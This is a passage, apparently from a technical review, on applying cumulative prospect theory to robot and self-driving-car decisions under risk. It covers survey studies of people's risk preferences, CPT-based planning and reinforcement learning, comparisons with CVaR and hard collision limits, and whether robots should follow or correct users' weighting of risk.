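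Other participants imagined riding in the self-driving car. They would die in any collision, so the middle was safest for them, but they also moved the car away from the fuller vehicle. Their adjustment was about a quarter smaller, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a follow-up survey, 92% of 108 people correctly identified the middle as the safest position for the self-driving car, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

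Earlier surveys, which asked about crashes where deaths were certain, had found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but wouldn't want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they face only a small risk instead of certain death. That's plausible, but the participants' risk was imaginary, which made it easy to accept. Krügel and Uhl propose repeating the experiment with participants who lose money whenever "their" car has a collision.

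The basic preference doesn't seem to be limited to Germany. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found that the vast majority in each did not simply minimise the chance of an accident.

People also care about what a car does after an accident. Krügel's thesis describes another survey, of 1,138 people in the United States, in which some scenarios stated that on one of the two courses, the car would stop after a fatal collision, call the police and record what had happened. This significantly changed which course people chose, although it didn't affect the number of deaths. Either theory could include this behaviour as part of the outcome, but an engineer who lists only collisions and delays would mistake its effect for a difference in how people weigh collisions and delays.

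### Staying in the lane

Expected harm doesn't fully explain people's preferences about how automated cars should behave. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, an automated car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either could lead to a collision. People's preferences changed considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the probabilities were unknown. They tended to see staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when swerving had a lower expected loss.

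This could mean that people give extra weight to the default, but they may also be adding risks that the question left out. Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that swerving is inherently much riskier than braking in a straight line. Suppose a survey gives a 50% chance of a collision for staying and 40% for swerving, with equal harm in either case. A participant who adds 15 percentage points to swerving for loss of control puts its risk at 55%, so expected utility predicts that she will prefer to stay, even though her choice looks like a bias under the survey's probabilities.

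When outcomes are certain, there is less room for such additions, and the default seems to matter less. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* compared two dilemmas in which staying on course had opposite results. In both, about a quarter of people chose to sacrifice the pedestrian. This fits Davnall's explanation, but the two studies differ too much to confirm it.

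In Meder and colleagues' second experiment, people judged the car's action knowing that it had hit someone. This knowledge affected their judgements of swerving more than their judgements of staying in the lane, and they judged swerving more harshly. A robot that learns from people's judgements of accident videos could therefore learn to swerve too rarely.

### Deciding for someone else

*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment in which people drawn at random from the Danish population made risky choices for themselves or for others, with real payments. People took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but made the same choices for both when they were not. In a 2013 working paper on the experiment, Andersson and colleagues fitted a model to the choices and attributed the extra risk to lower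 loss aversion. They suggest that people react less emotionally to someone else's losses than to their own.

If the same is true of robots, a λ estimated from a user's own gambles will be too high for choices that affect other people. With the other CPT parameters at their standard values, lowering λ from 2.25 to 1 raises the maximum collision risk at which the user accepts the hallway from about 0.45% to about 1.3%.

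It is unclear whether the result carries over. When someone takes a financial risk on another person's behalf, that person can usually gain as well as lose. In the hallway, the user saves time but the pedestrian might get hurt. The user's loss aversion might fall because the injury isn't hers, but she might also consider injuring a stranger worse than being injured herself. If λ falls from 2.25 to 1 while the value of a collision falls from −100 to about −251, the two changes cancel out and CPT predicts the same choice as before. An engineer who found no difference between the user's choices for herself and for others could wrongly conclude that neither her loss aversion nor the value she places on a collision had changed.

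### A direct test

Very few studies have people compare the outcome distributions of a robot's actions, although a robot needs those comparisons to learn what risks people want it to take. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Krügel and Uhl's road-worker scenarios come closest to such a comparison among studies with people, but each person answered one question, and each option had only one possible accident.

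A better experiment would show people two robot routes, with every possible outcome and its probability, and ask which one the robot should take. It could use grids of 200 figures and include these two questions, in which trips are otherwise uneventful and equally long:

| Question | Route C | Route D | Standard CPT predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large risks | Someone has to jump aside on every trip | 15% chance of a collision | D |
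| Small risks | 10% chance that someone has to jump aside | 1.5% chance of a collision | C |

In the CPT predictions, an uneventful trip has a value of 0, making someone jump aside −20 and a collision −100. The second question divides both risks by ten. This is another common-ratio test, so an expected-utility user must prefer the same route in both questions. The researchers should also vary the collision risk to find the level at which each person switches routes. A user who follows standard CPT switches at about 18% in the first question and 1.1% in the second, whereas an expected-utility user who switches at 18% in the first must switch at 1.8% in the second.

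Each participant would answer for several situations. In one, she carries the parcel herself and might get hurt. In others, a robot carries it and might hurt her, a colleague who has agreed to share the hallway with it, or a visitor who hasn't. Comparing the first situation with the one where the robot might hurt her would show whether handing the task to a machine changes her choices. Comparing the robot situations with each other, keeping the robot and the odds the same, would show how her choices depend on who bears the risk.

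Both routes in the table involve only losses, so the experiment also needs questions like the original one about the hallway to measure λ. It should also include a question without risk, such as how many times someone would have to jump aside for that to be as bad as one collision. Half the participants should choose for a single trip, and the other half should choose a setting for every robot in the building.

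The experiment can't injure anyone, but it can put money at stake. A robot could run the chosen route past foam figures, and each collision would take money from either the participant or another person, depending on the situation. The researchers should compare the three models on answers that weren't used to fit them. They should also test whether a weighting function fitted to a participant's choices about her own walks predicts her choices for the robot when only the outcome values are refitted. If it does, the engineer can learn how a user weighs probabilities from her choices between gambles for herself, and ask separately how bad she thinks it would be for the robot to hurt someone else.

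## How a robot plans with a prospect-theory model

A robot can use cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to predict what a person will do, then choose the action with the highest average reward for itself. This only requires CPT to forecast people well. The robot can instead score its own actions by their CPT values and choose the highest-scoring one. The robot itself then becomes loss-averse and overweights rare events, whether or not it should, and it needs a different planning algorithm.

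### Planning around a person

To plan around a risk-sensitive person, the robot takes each of its possible actions in turn and does the following:

1. List the options that this action leaves the person, with the outcomes and probabilities of each.
2. Calculate the CPT value of each option.
3. Convert the values into the chance that she picks each option, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Average the robot's own reward over her possible responses.

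It then takes the action with the highest average, watches what she does and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a robot and a person are approaching the same doorway. If the robot keeps going, the person can walk on or wait. Walking on has the same outcomes and chances for her as route A, and waiting is worth 5 to her, like route B. With β = 1, each model therefore makes the same prediction as it did for the routes. If the robot keeps going, its reward is 10 if she waits and −5 on average if she walks on, because it then has to brake hard. If it lets her go first, its reward is 4.

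| Robot's model of the person | Chance that she waits | Robot's average if it keeps going | If it yields | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 6% | −4.1 | 4 | Yield |
| Standard CPT | 99.6% | 9.9 | 4 | Keep going |

A robot with the wrong model of a person's risk preferences either wastes time or brakes suddenly close to people. Even the right model can lead the robot to push ahead of people, because it goes first whenever it predicts that a person is cautious enough to wait. If the engineer doesn't want that, the robot's reward has to penalize the person's delay.

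The robot usually won't know a new partner's attitude to risk. It can start by giving each model a probability of 50% and update these with Bayes' rule. At 50%, continuing is worth 2.9 on average, so the robot yields. If it then sees the partner wait for another robot at a similar doorway, the probability of the CPT model rises to about 95%, and continuing is worth 9.2. But a robot that always yields never gives her a choice, so it learns nothing about her attitude to risk from its own encounters.

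Smith and Zhang built their Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind for this problem. It lets a robot reason about and adapt to a partner whose risk sensitivity is unknown. In their simulations, the team performed better and worked together more fluently when the robot used this model than when it assumed a rational partner. The robot was also more predictable and complied better with its partner's risk preferences. As with the cup-stacking robot, this doesn't show that CPT would beat a fitted utility curve.

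The person at the doorway may also be predicting the robot. In a full game-theoretic treatment, each side's best action depends on the other's, so their reasoning about each other never ends. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) limits this reasoning by giving each player a level. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on. Each player uses CPT to value the other's possible moves. In simulations of two agents moving through a shared space, the paper's method recovered the agents' rewards, levels of reasoning and risk parameters from their behaviour. Its reward estimates were more accurate than those of a method that assumed the agents were risk-neutral.

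However, their proof that the calculation converges requires every reward to be at least 1. With the reference point at 0, no reward then counts as a loss, so λ has no effect. Adding a constant to every reward could meet the condition, but under CPT this can change which action a player prefers. The method therefore leaves out CPT's treatment of losses, the part of the theory that matters most in a collision.

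### Scoring a whole run

When the robot maximises a CPT value itself, it usually applies CPT to the return, the total reward of a run. Papers on this topic write the value as an integral, which also covers continuous outcomes:

$$V(X) = \int_0^{\infty} w^+\big(P(v(X) > z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^{\infty} w^-\big(P(-v(X) > z)\big)\,dz$$

Here X is the uncertain return and v is the CPT value function. On route A, a quick arrival has a value of 7.59, so the chance of a gain worth more than z is 98% until z reaches 7.59 and zero after that. The first integral is therefore the quick arrival's decision weight times its value. The second integral is the same product for the collision, so the result matches the six-step calculation.

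A robot rarely knows these probabilities, so it estimates them from simulated runs. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, sort n returns from worst to best and treat each as having probability 1/n. The i-th return then gets the weight

$$w^+\!\left(\tfrac{n+1-i}{n}\right) - w^+\!\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right) \text{ if it is a gain}, \qquad w^-\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - w^-\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right) \text{ if it is a loss}$$

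The estimate is the sum of the weighted values. It approaches the true CPT value as n grows, but it can be badly wrong for a small batch. With 50 runs of route A, it depends on how many collisions occur:

| Collisions in 50 runs | Chance of such a batch | Estimated value of route A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 37% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 19% | −6.4 |

Route B is worth 4.1, so the robot would choose the hallway after about a third of batches. Averaging the estimates from many batches doesn't fix this. The average is about +0.2, well above the true −1.5, because the first collision in a batch adds more weight than the second. The robot has to pool the runs before it applies the weights.

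The robot also needs more runs to estimate a prospect-theory value than to estimate an ordinary average. Under Prashanth and colleagues' guarantee, halving the error takes four times as many runs if the weighting function's slope is limited, but nearly ten times as many with Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains, which is infinitely steep at 0 and 1.

### Why the robot can't plan one step at a time

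Robots usually plan with dynamic programming. The software finds the best action at the last step, records its value, and uses that value to choose the action at the step before. This works for expected reward because the average reward for a trip is the sum of the average rewards for its parts, but cumulative prospect theory (CPT) values don't add up this way.

A car drives two stretches of road, each with a 2% chance of a collision that ends the trip. Standard CPT gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of 6.2%, so weighting the stretches separately gives a total of about 12.5%. The chance of a collision on the whole trip is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, and CPT gives that a weight of 9.6%.

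The gap grows when the software divides the trip more finely. Suppose it splits the 2% risk in the hallway evenly across the steps of the journey:

| Steps | Risk per step | Sum of the separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | About 0.2% | 14% |
| 100 | About 0.02% | 28% |

A robot that weights each step separately therefore becomes more cautious when a programmer shortens its time step, even though the hallway is no more dangerous. An engineer who fits γ and δ to questions about whole trips can't use them in such a planner without refitting them.

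Some researchers apply CPT at each step anyway, because they can then use dynamic programming again. The review *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes Tian and colleagues' version of this as "nested" CPT. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, also optimise a sum of step-by-step CPT costs, and their robot can learn to do this without a model of its surroundings. Optimising step-by-step CPT values is different from optimising the CPT value of the return, and can lead to different behaviour.

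Brihaye and colleagues extend their betting example to two bets and show that the plan depends on whether the planner applies CPT to each bet separately or to both together. The safe option has the higher CPT value on a single bet, so a planner that evaluated each bet separately would take it twice. A planner that evaluated both bets together would choose one safe bet and one risky bet. With the standard parameters, that plan has a CPT value of 21.9, compared with 21.8 for two safe bets and 20.5 for two risky bets. A planner that maximised expected reward would take the risky bet twice.

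### Plans that the robot would abandon

Maximising the CPT value of the whole return creates another problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The robot can make a plan and later prefer a different one, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

In the earlier lift example, the lift is broken half the time and the hallway carries a 0.375% risk of a collision. Before the robot knows whether the lift works, a plan to use the hallway is worth 1.5 under standard CPT and a plan to go the long way round is worth 1.7, so the robot plans to go round. Once the lift has taken it upstairs, the hallway is worth 4.5 and the long way 4.1, so it would now choose the hallway.

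The engineer can make the robot keep to its original plan, but the robot then takes a route that it now scores lower than the alternative. If the robot replans at every step, it may never follow the plan that scored highest at the start. Per-step CPT avoids this conflict by dropping the objective that causes it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, has the same problem. If the robot averages the worst 10% of trips in the lift example, it again plans to go round but then prefers the hallway. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* distinguishes two corresponding versions, one that commits to a level of risk sensitivity at the first choice and one that applies the same level again at every step. The independence axiom prevents this conflict under expected utility, provided the robot keeps track of the reward it has already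 collected.

### What the best policy looks like

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation. If the robot maximizes expected reward, there is always a best policy that picks the same action every time a given situation arises, whatever happened earlier. *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2025) proves that under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

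Their proof uses a weighting function that emphasises the best 10% of outcomes. Suppose, for example, that the function gives half of the total weight to the best 10% of outcomes and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. A safe route gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. With a linear value function, the safe route scores 5 and the risky one 5.6, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 6.4. The coin toss keeps a 10% chance of getting 10, which is enough to fill the best 10% of outcomes, and raises many of the other outcomes from 0 to 5. But if the toss selects the safe route, the robot would then score higher by tossing again.

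Lepel and Barakat also show that without probability weighting, CPT becomes expected utility with a curved utility function, and the robot doesn't need to randomise. It only needs to know its situation, the time and the total reward so far. It can ignore that total in every possible task only if the utility function is a straight line or an exponential, such as the −e^(−0.02x) used earlier for the two routes. With probability weighting, even an exponential function doesn't always let the robot ignore the total.

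Brihaye and colleagues studied tasks in which the robot receives a reward only when it reaches a final state. They proved that the best policy may need to randomise between actions, but never needs to depend on how the robot reached its present state. An engineer can put many tasks with summed rewards into this form by including the time and the running total in the state. This makes the planning problem larger. With 1,000 positions, 50 time steps and 200 possible totals, there are up to 10 million states.

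Brihaye and colleagues can calculate the CPT value of a fixed policy to any chosen precision in polynomial time, which is usually manageable. Finding the best policy takes at most exponential time, though the exponential growth depends on particular features of the task, not just its size. They settle for approximate answers partly because CPT's parameters are only estimates. Their method requires all the transition probabilities, but unlike the learning methods below, it stops with a guaranteed precision.

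### Searching for a good policy

For larger tasks, or when the probabilities are unknown, the robot can adjust its policy by trial and error. Prashanth and colleagues do this with simultaneous perturbation. The software changes all the policy's parameters at once, each randomly up or down by a small amount, and estimates the CPT value from a batch of runs. It then reverses every change and estimates the value again from a second batch. The difference between the two estimates indicates which way to move each parameter. This takes two batches, whereas testing 1,000 parameters separately in both directions would take 2,000.

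The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic lights, using the delays under a fixed-time controller as the reference point. They trained one controller on average delay, one on expected utility with a curved utility function, and one on CPT. The most common CPT scores were about −240, −100 and +27 respectively. Because the third controller was trained on the same CPT score used in the test, its higher score shows that the search works but doesn't show that drivers would prefer its traffic lights. The researchers list an online experiment with people as future work.

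Simultaneous perturbation gives a noisy direction when a policy has many parameters. Lepel and Barakat instead derived a formula for the direction:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(R)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

In this formula, J is the policy's CPT value, R is the return of a run, and π is the probability of taking action a after history h. An ordinary policy gradient has R in place of φ(R), so it makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. The function φ adjusts the return for the slope of the weighting function, which measures how much the decision weights would change if such runs became slightly more common. The software estimates φ from a sorted batch of returns. In tests on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares, this method performed much better on the larger grids than simultaneous perturbation did.

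Lepel and Barakat's proof, like Ramasubramanian and colleagues', assumes a limit on the slope of the weighting function. Neither Tversky and Kahneman's function nor Prelec's has such a limit, so code that uses them needs to limit the slope very close to 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat also assume that the engineer already knows the person's value and weighting functions. Any mistake in fitting these functions carries over into the robot's policy.

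Both methods can also stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Suppose the robot takes the hallway on nearly every trip. Then φ is about 26 for a quick arrival, −261 for a collision and 14 for the slow trip. The hallway averages about 20 against 14 for the long way, so the update makes the hallway even more likely, although always taking it scores −1.5 and always going the long way scores 4.1. Moving 5% of trips to the long way lowers the score to −1.6, because the robot gives up a near-certain quick arrival, to which CPT gives extra weight. Only a larger shift raises the score. The engineer should start the search from several policies, including cautious ones, and compare the final CPT values on new runs.

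### A robot in a simulated crowd

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, used this approach to train a neural network to steer a robot through a simulated crowd. They first trained the network to maximise expected reward. They then froze every layer except the last, reset the last layer to random values, and retrained it by simultaneous perturbation. For comparison, they retrained the last layer in the same way for expected reward and for CVaR over the worst 25% of runs.

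The pedestrians couldn't see the robot, which made collisions hard to avoid. The robot earned up to 1 point for covering the whole distance to its goal and lost 0.02 points per unit of time. A run ended when it reached the goal, hit someone or ran out of time. The researchers trained it with 10 pedestrians, then tested each version on 5,000 runs with 10 pedestrians and 5,000 with 11 to 15.

| Pedestrians | Objective | Average reward | Worst 1% score below | Reached the goal without a collision |
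|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Expected reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| 10 | CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| 10 | CPT | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| 11–15 | Expected reward | 0.358 | −0.066 | 18.8% |
| 11–15 | CVaR | 0.239 | −0.020 | 1.8% |
| 11–15 | CPT | 0.375 | −0.123 | 24.0% |

The CPT robot moved slightly more slowly than the expected-reward robot and reached its goal more often. Markowitz and colleagues report that both differences persisted in larger crowds. The CPT robot's worst 1% was better than the expected-reward robot's with 10 pedestrians, but worse in the larger crowds.

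The CPT robot also earned a higher average reward than the robot trained to maximise average reward. The second robot can't have found the best policy for its own objective, so some of CPT's advantage may come from training that happened to go better. The paper's standard errors only measure variation between test runs, so ruling this out would require training each version several times.

Collisions carried no separate penalty and only stopped the robot from earning more points for progress. A robot that headed straight for the goal at full speed and hit someone halfway would score about 0.4. It could score below zero only by spending time without getting much closer to the goal, so the worst 1% column mostly measures this kind of delay. This may be why the CVaR robot had the best figures in that column while almost never reaching its goal. Its runs were also the shortest, which suggests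 that most of them ended in collisions.

For a similar reason, Markowitz and colleagues made the reference point depend on how far the robot got in each run, so that it wouldn't gain from hitting a pedestrian early and saving time. A collision penalty would have addressed the problem more directly, because no rule for combining outcomes can make a robot careful about something that barely affects its reward.

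### Choosing between CPT, CVaR and a hard limit

An engineer can use CPT, CVaR or a hard limit on the chance of harm when the robot scores its own actions. With a hard limit, for example a 1% chance of a collision per trip, the robot rules out every policy that exceeds the limit and picks the remaining policy with the highest expected reward.

| Rule | When it fits | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
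| CPT | The robot should copy the trade-offs of a particular user, at risks her answers covered | Choices flip when the reference point or weighting formula changes; the robot takes bigger risks when it is late |
| CVaR | Bad outcomes are tolerable but should count for more than their probability | The robot gives up almost all progress to improve its worst runs; choices flip when the share of worst outcomes changes |
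| Hard limit | Extra speed should never justify more than a certain chance of harm | The robot stops because no action is allowed; it uses the whole allowance to save a second |

CPT's most worrying failure is that it can make a robot take dangerous risks to avoid a loss. With the standard parameters, a robot facing a sure loss of 40 would choose a 50% chance of a collision and a 50% chance of a quick arrival instead. If the reference point is an on-time delivery, a robot running very late could therefore start to risk hitting pedestrians. Testing the robot on late trips as well as ordinary ones would reveal this before it is deployed.

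CVaR has no reference point, so it doesn't have this problem. It is also a coherent risk measure, while Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that CPT breaks two of the four conditions for coherence. Adding a fixed cost to a plan doesn't always raise its CPT value by that amount, and the CPT value of two combined costs can be higher than the sum of their separate values. They say CPT satisfies the condition that doubling every cost doubles the value, but with the standard exponents the value rises by a factor of only 1.84.

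CVaR measures only the tail, so if a robot scores a route by the average of its worst 10% of trips, making the other 90% faster doesn't improve the score. The estimate also rests on few runs. In a batch of 50, the worst 10% is five runs, and if none of them contains a collision, route A looks perfectly safe.

A hard limit is easier to explain to the people in the hallway, but the engineer must set it for the whole trip. If she allows a 0.1% risk at each of 100 steps, the robot can reach a 9.5% risk per trip without breaking the rule. She also needs enough data to check the limit, such as 299 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. When every route exceeds the limit, the robot needs a safe fallback, such as stopping in a quiet corridor, though stopping may not be safe in front of a fire exit.

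The engineer could combine these rules by first removing every route that exceeds the collision limit, then ranking the rest with a model fitted to the user's choices. A 1% limit would rule out route A whatever the user's λ. The robot would still use her risk attitude to choose between a route with a 0.2% chance of a collision and a slower one with none, but an error in her fitted weighting function could no longer send it down a hallway with a 2% risk. Markowitz and colleagues also planned to combine CPT with constrained learning as a next step.

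## Whether a robot should follow or correct people's weighting of risk

After fitting a CPT model to a user's answers, an engineer can have the robot copy the user's choices, maximise expected reward using the user's reward weights, or keep some of the user's departures from expected reward and drop others. In the route example, a robot that copies the standard CPT user takes the long way round, and one that maximises the user's expected reward takes the hallway. A robot that keeps the user's value function but uses the true probabilities also takes the hallway, which it scores only slightly higher than the long way round.

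A model's good fit to people's choices doesn't settle whether a robot should follow or correct their weighting of risk. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section *Prospect Theory*) accepts that prospect theory predicts people's behaviour better than utility theory does, but still bases its artificial agents on utility theory. Those agents should take account of how people reason when interacting with them, but they don't have to reason the same way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to think about the choice. If the system is a proxy for its user, it should replicate the user's attitude to risk. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk so that it produces good outcomes.

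### The case for correction

A robot can't follow some of the patterns that CPT describes. Suppose a user picks the long way when she reads "98% arrive" and the hallway when she reads "2% collide", though both describe the same trip. The robot can't take both routes, so the engineer has to discard at least one of her answers.

Probability weighting is harder to dismiss. The main argument against it is that it leads people to act against their own interests over a series of choices. In the example where the lift is broken half the time and the risk of a collision is 0.375%, the standard CPT user plans to go round but prefers the hallway once the lift turns out to work. If the robot's default is the hallway, she pays 0.01 points to change the setting and, if the lift works, another 0.01 to change it back. If the lift is broken, the robot goes nowhere and she has wasted the first payment. She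 would have been better off leaving the setting alone either way. Someone who obeys the independence axiom never makes a series of choices that leaves her worse off whether or not the lift works.

The axiom can be good advice even though people often break it. Ahmed makes this point in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* about a simpler axiom, which rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Ahmed says this axiom is plausibly false as a description of people, but the case for it as a requirement of rationality is much stronger.

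The other argument for correction is that the weights are mistakes. If the user treats 2% as 6.2% because she has misjudged the risk, she would presumably want the robot to use the real figure. But as de Souza and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky didn't mean decision weights as mistaken beliefs. Researchers also still disagree about how much of the pattern comes from the complexity of the question. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an attitude to risk can be difficult to separate from an error about probability.

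Even if the user is inconsistent, requiring consistency doesn't determine which of her choices should change. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem in the Global Priorities Institute's seminar *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, about people whose attitudes to small and large stakes are inconsistent with each other. In the lift example, the standard CPT user accepts the hallway when the risk is below 0.45% if the lift always works, and below 0.30% if it works half the time. Expected utility requires a single cutoff, and either number would satisfy it. An engineer who substitutes expected reward and keeps the collision at −100 gets a cutoff of 4.5%, which is about ten times the highest risk the user accepted and a much larger change than consistency requires.

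### Cleaning the answers before using them

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a compromise for decision analysis, where an analyst asks a client about gambles and then recommends the option with the highest expected utility. They argue that the recommendation should follow expected utility even though the client's answers don't. The analyst should therefore use prospect theory to infer the client's utilities from the answers, then use those utilities to calculate each option's expected utility.

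Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the correction for a common type of question. For the routes, the user would say what chance p of a quick arrival, with a collision otherwise, is exactly as good as the certain slow trip. If a quick arrival has utility 1 and a collision 0, expected utility sets the slow trip's utility to p. The corrected utility is

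$$\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

This treats loss aversion as a bias too, and assumes that the certain option is her reference point.

Suppose she answers 99.6%. If a quick arrival is worth 10 and a slow one 5, her uncorrected answer implies that a collision is worth −1,240. Correcting it with the standard parameters gives the slow trip a utility of 0.951, on a scale where a collision is 0 and a quick arrival is 1, which implies that a collision is worth about −93. At a 2% risk of collision, the correction raises the hallway's average from −15 to 7.9. This is higher than the slow trip's 5, so the robot switches to the hallway.

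That is a very large correction to base on parameters from other people's choices about money. In their 2005 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues tested how well such corrections work. Sixty-five economics students in Murcia valued two states of poor health through five types of question, each asked with three lengths of life. The five types should agree once the analyst has removed the biases. Of 60 comparisons between types, 44 showed a significant difference under expected utility with a linear value for years of life. The standard prospect-theory parameters reduced this to 33, and parameters fitted to the students reduced it to 15. Part of the last improvement arose because the researchers chose the fitted parameters to make the answers agree. These parameters also implied less distortion of probability than the standard ones. One set, λ = 2.13, γ = 0.93 and δ = 0.80, would value the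 collision in the example at about −190, twice as bad as under the standard correction.

The two types of question that compared one risky option with another gave similar utilities without any correction, so an engineer could try to avoid options with a certain outcome. But those questions used a 35% chance of the middle outcome and otherwise the worst. For the routes, that would mean a 65% chance of a collision, far from the 2% she cares about. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* offers another way to avoid the problem. Its method, like Hines and Larson's, finds utilities that don't depend on how people weight probabilities, but it requires a few more questions.

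All of these methods assume that the user would want the distortion removed. If she really considers a collision as bad as −1,240, the correction sends her robot down a hallway she would value at −15. The 2001 proposal applies only when the analyst can't go back to the client and correct the biases with her, whereas a robot's user is usually still available to ask.

### Caring about the spread of outcomes

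People might also have good reasons to care about more than the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. If these numbers are utilities, both tosses have an average utility of 4.5, yet hardly anyone would regard them as equally good.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) describes a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Even a 34% chance of saving three saves slightly more people on average than the certain rescue, and it's very hard to see what would be wrong with refusing that gamble. A curved utility function could produce the cautious choice at 50%, but only if saving the second and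 third people together counted for less than saving the first. Someone who values all lives equally can't accept that explanation of her own choice.

Lara Buchak developed a theory for such people in her 2013 book, which Briggs (2015) reviewed in *Risk and Rationality*. Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ as the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ,

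$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})]$$

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r is convex, such as r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case, so she is cautious. (Briggs prints the labels for convex and concave the other way round, but the review's example treats p² as cautious.)

For the hallway, the formula gives −100 + r(0.98) × 110. With r(p) = p², this is 5.6, just above the long way's 5, so she accepts the hallway. If she gives the collision the standard CPT weight of 6.2%, r(0.98) is 0.938 and the hallway is worth only 3.1, so she refuses it. The theory can therefore make rare disasters count for more than their probability, as CPT does, but it has no reference point or separate loss aversion, so rewording the question can't change the answer. Buchak also presents it as an account of what is rational, whereas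 CPT only describes what people do. It therefore gives an engineer a principled way to keep the extra weight on rare disasters while dropping CPT's other departures from expected reward.

### Objections to risk-weighted utility

Risk-weighted utility also violates independence. With r(p) = p² and a 2% risk of a collision, the user prefers the hallway when the lift works, valuing it at 5.6 and the long way at 5. If the lift is broken half the time and she must choose before finding out, the hallway is worth 0.4 and the long way 1.25, so she plans to take the long way. She could then pay to change the setting and pay again to change it back, like the CPT user.

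Buchak replies that this assumes a naive chooser, who does whatever looks best at each step without considering what she will do next. A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it, so nobody can exploit her. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will change her mind and allows for it. Oddly, though, she will give up points to avoid learning something. In the example, she knows that she would switch to the hallway if she learned that the lift worked, so she would give up as much as 0.84 points to commit to the long way before finding out. Keeping the points and going the long way anyway would be better whatever happened. Buchak answers that this plan isn't really available to her, because she can't directly choose what she will do later.

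The naive objection is weaker for robots, since an engineer can program the robot to keep to its plan. The sophisticated objection could be serious, because a robot that plans in the sophisticated way might avoid reading a lift sensor even when reading it uses no resources, and few users would recognise that as their own attitude to risk.

Another objection is that a risk-seeking person might bet at worse than even odds both on an event and against it, and so be certain to lose. Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what else the person already holds, so her theory doesn't imply that they should take both bets together. Briggs sees this as a drawback as well as a defence, because it becomes hard to value one part of a plan without the rest. CPT has the same difficulty, as described in the planning section.

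Pettigrew and Briggs later argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Pettigrew added that expected utility can represent Buchak's preferences after all. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2020) defends her original claims. Engineers have to decide how robots should treat risk before philosophers agree. But this kind of caution at least has a serious defence, while nobody defends choices that change with the wording of the options.

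### When the user bears the risk

When only the user can get hurt, there is a further reason to follow her preference, which holds whether or not she is rational. Suppose a robot arm passes her hot drinks and she prefers a slow handover to a fast one that spills on her 2% of the time. She bears both the risk and the delay, so overriding her because the fast handover scores better on average would be paternalistic, even if that average is correct.

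Thoma uses this kind of argument to support settings that let users choose how much risk their machine takes. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so neither a manufacturer nor a regulator should impose one view on everyone. When the designer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Thoma suggests using the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Her consent means little if she has misunderstood the odds. The engineer could tell her that her setting makes every handover two seconds slower and avoids about two spills in 100, then ask whether she wants to keep it. If she does, her answer is a better reason for the robot to follow the setting than any fitted weighting function. They can also discuss the risk-taking that CPT predicts when people face losses, because a user who would gamble on a spill when she's late might, at a calmer moment, want the robot to refuse.

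### When someone else bears the risk

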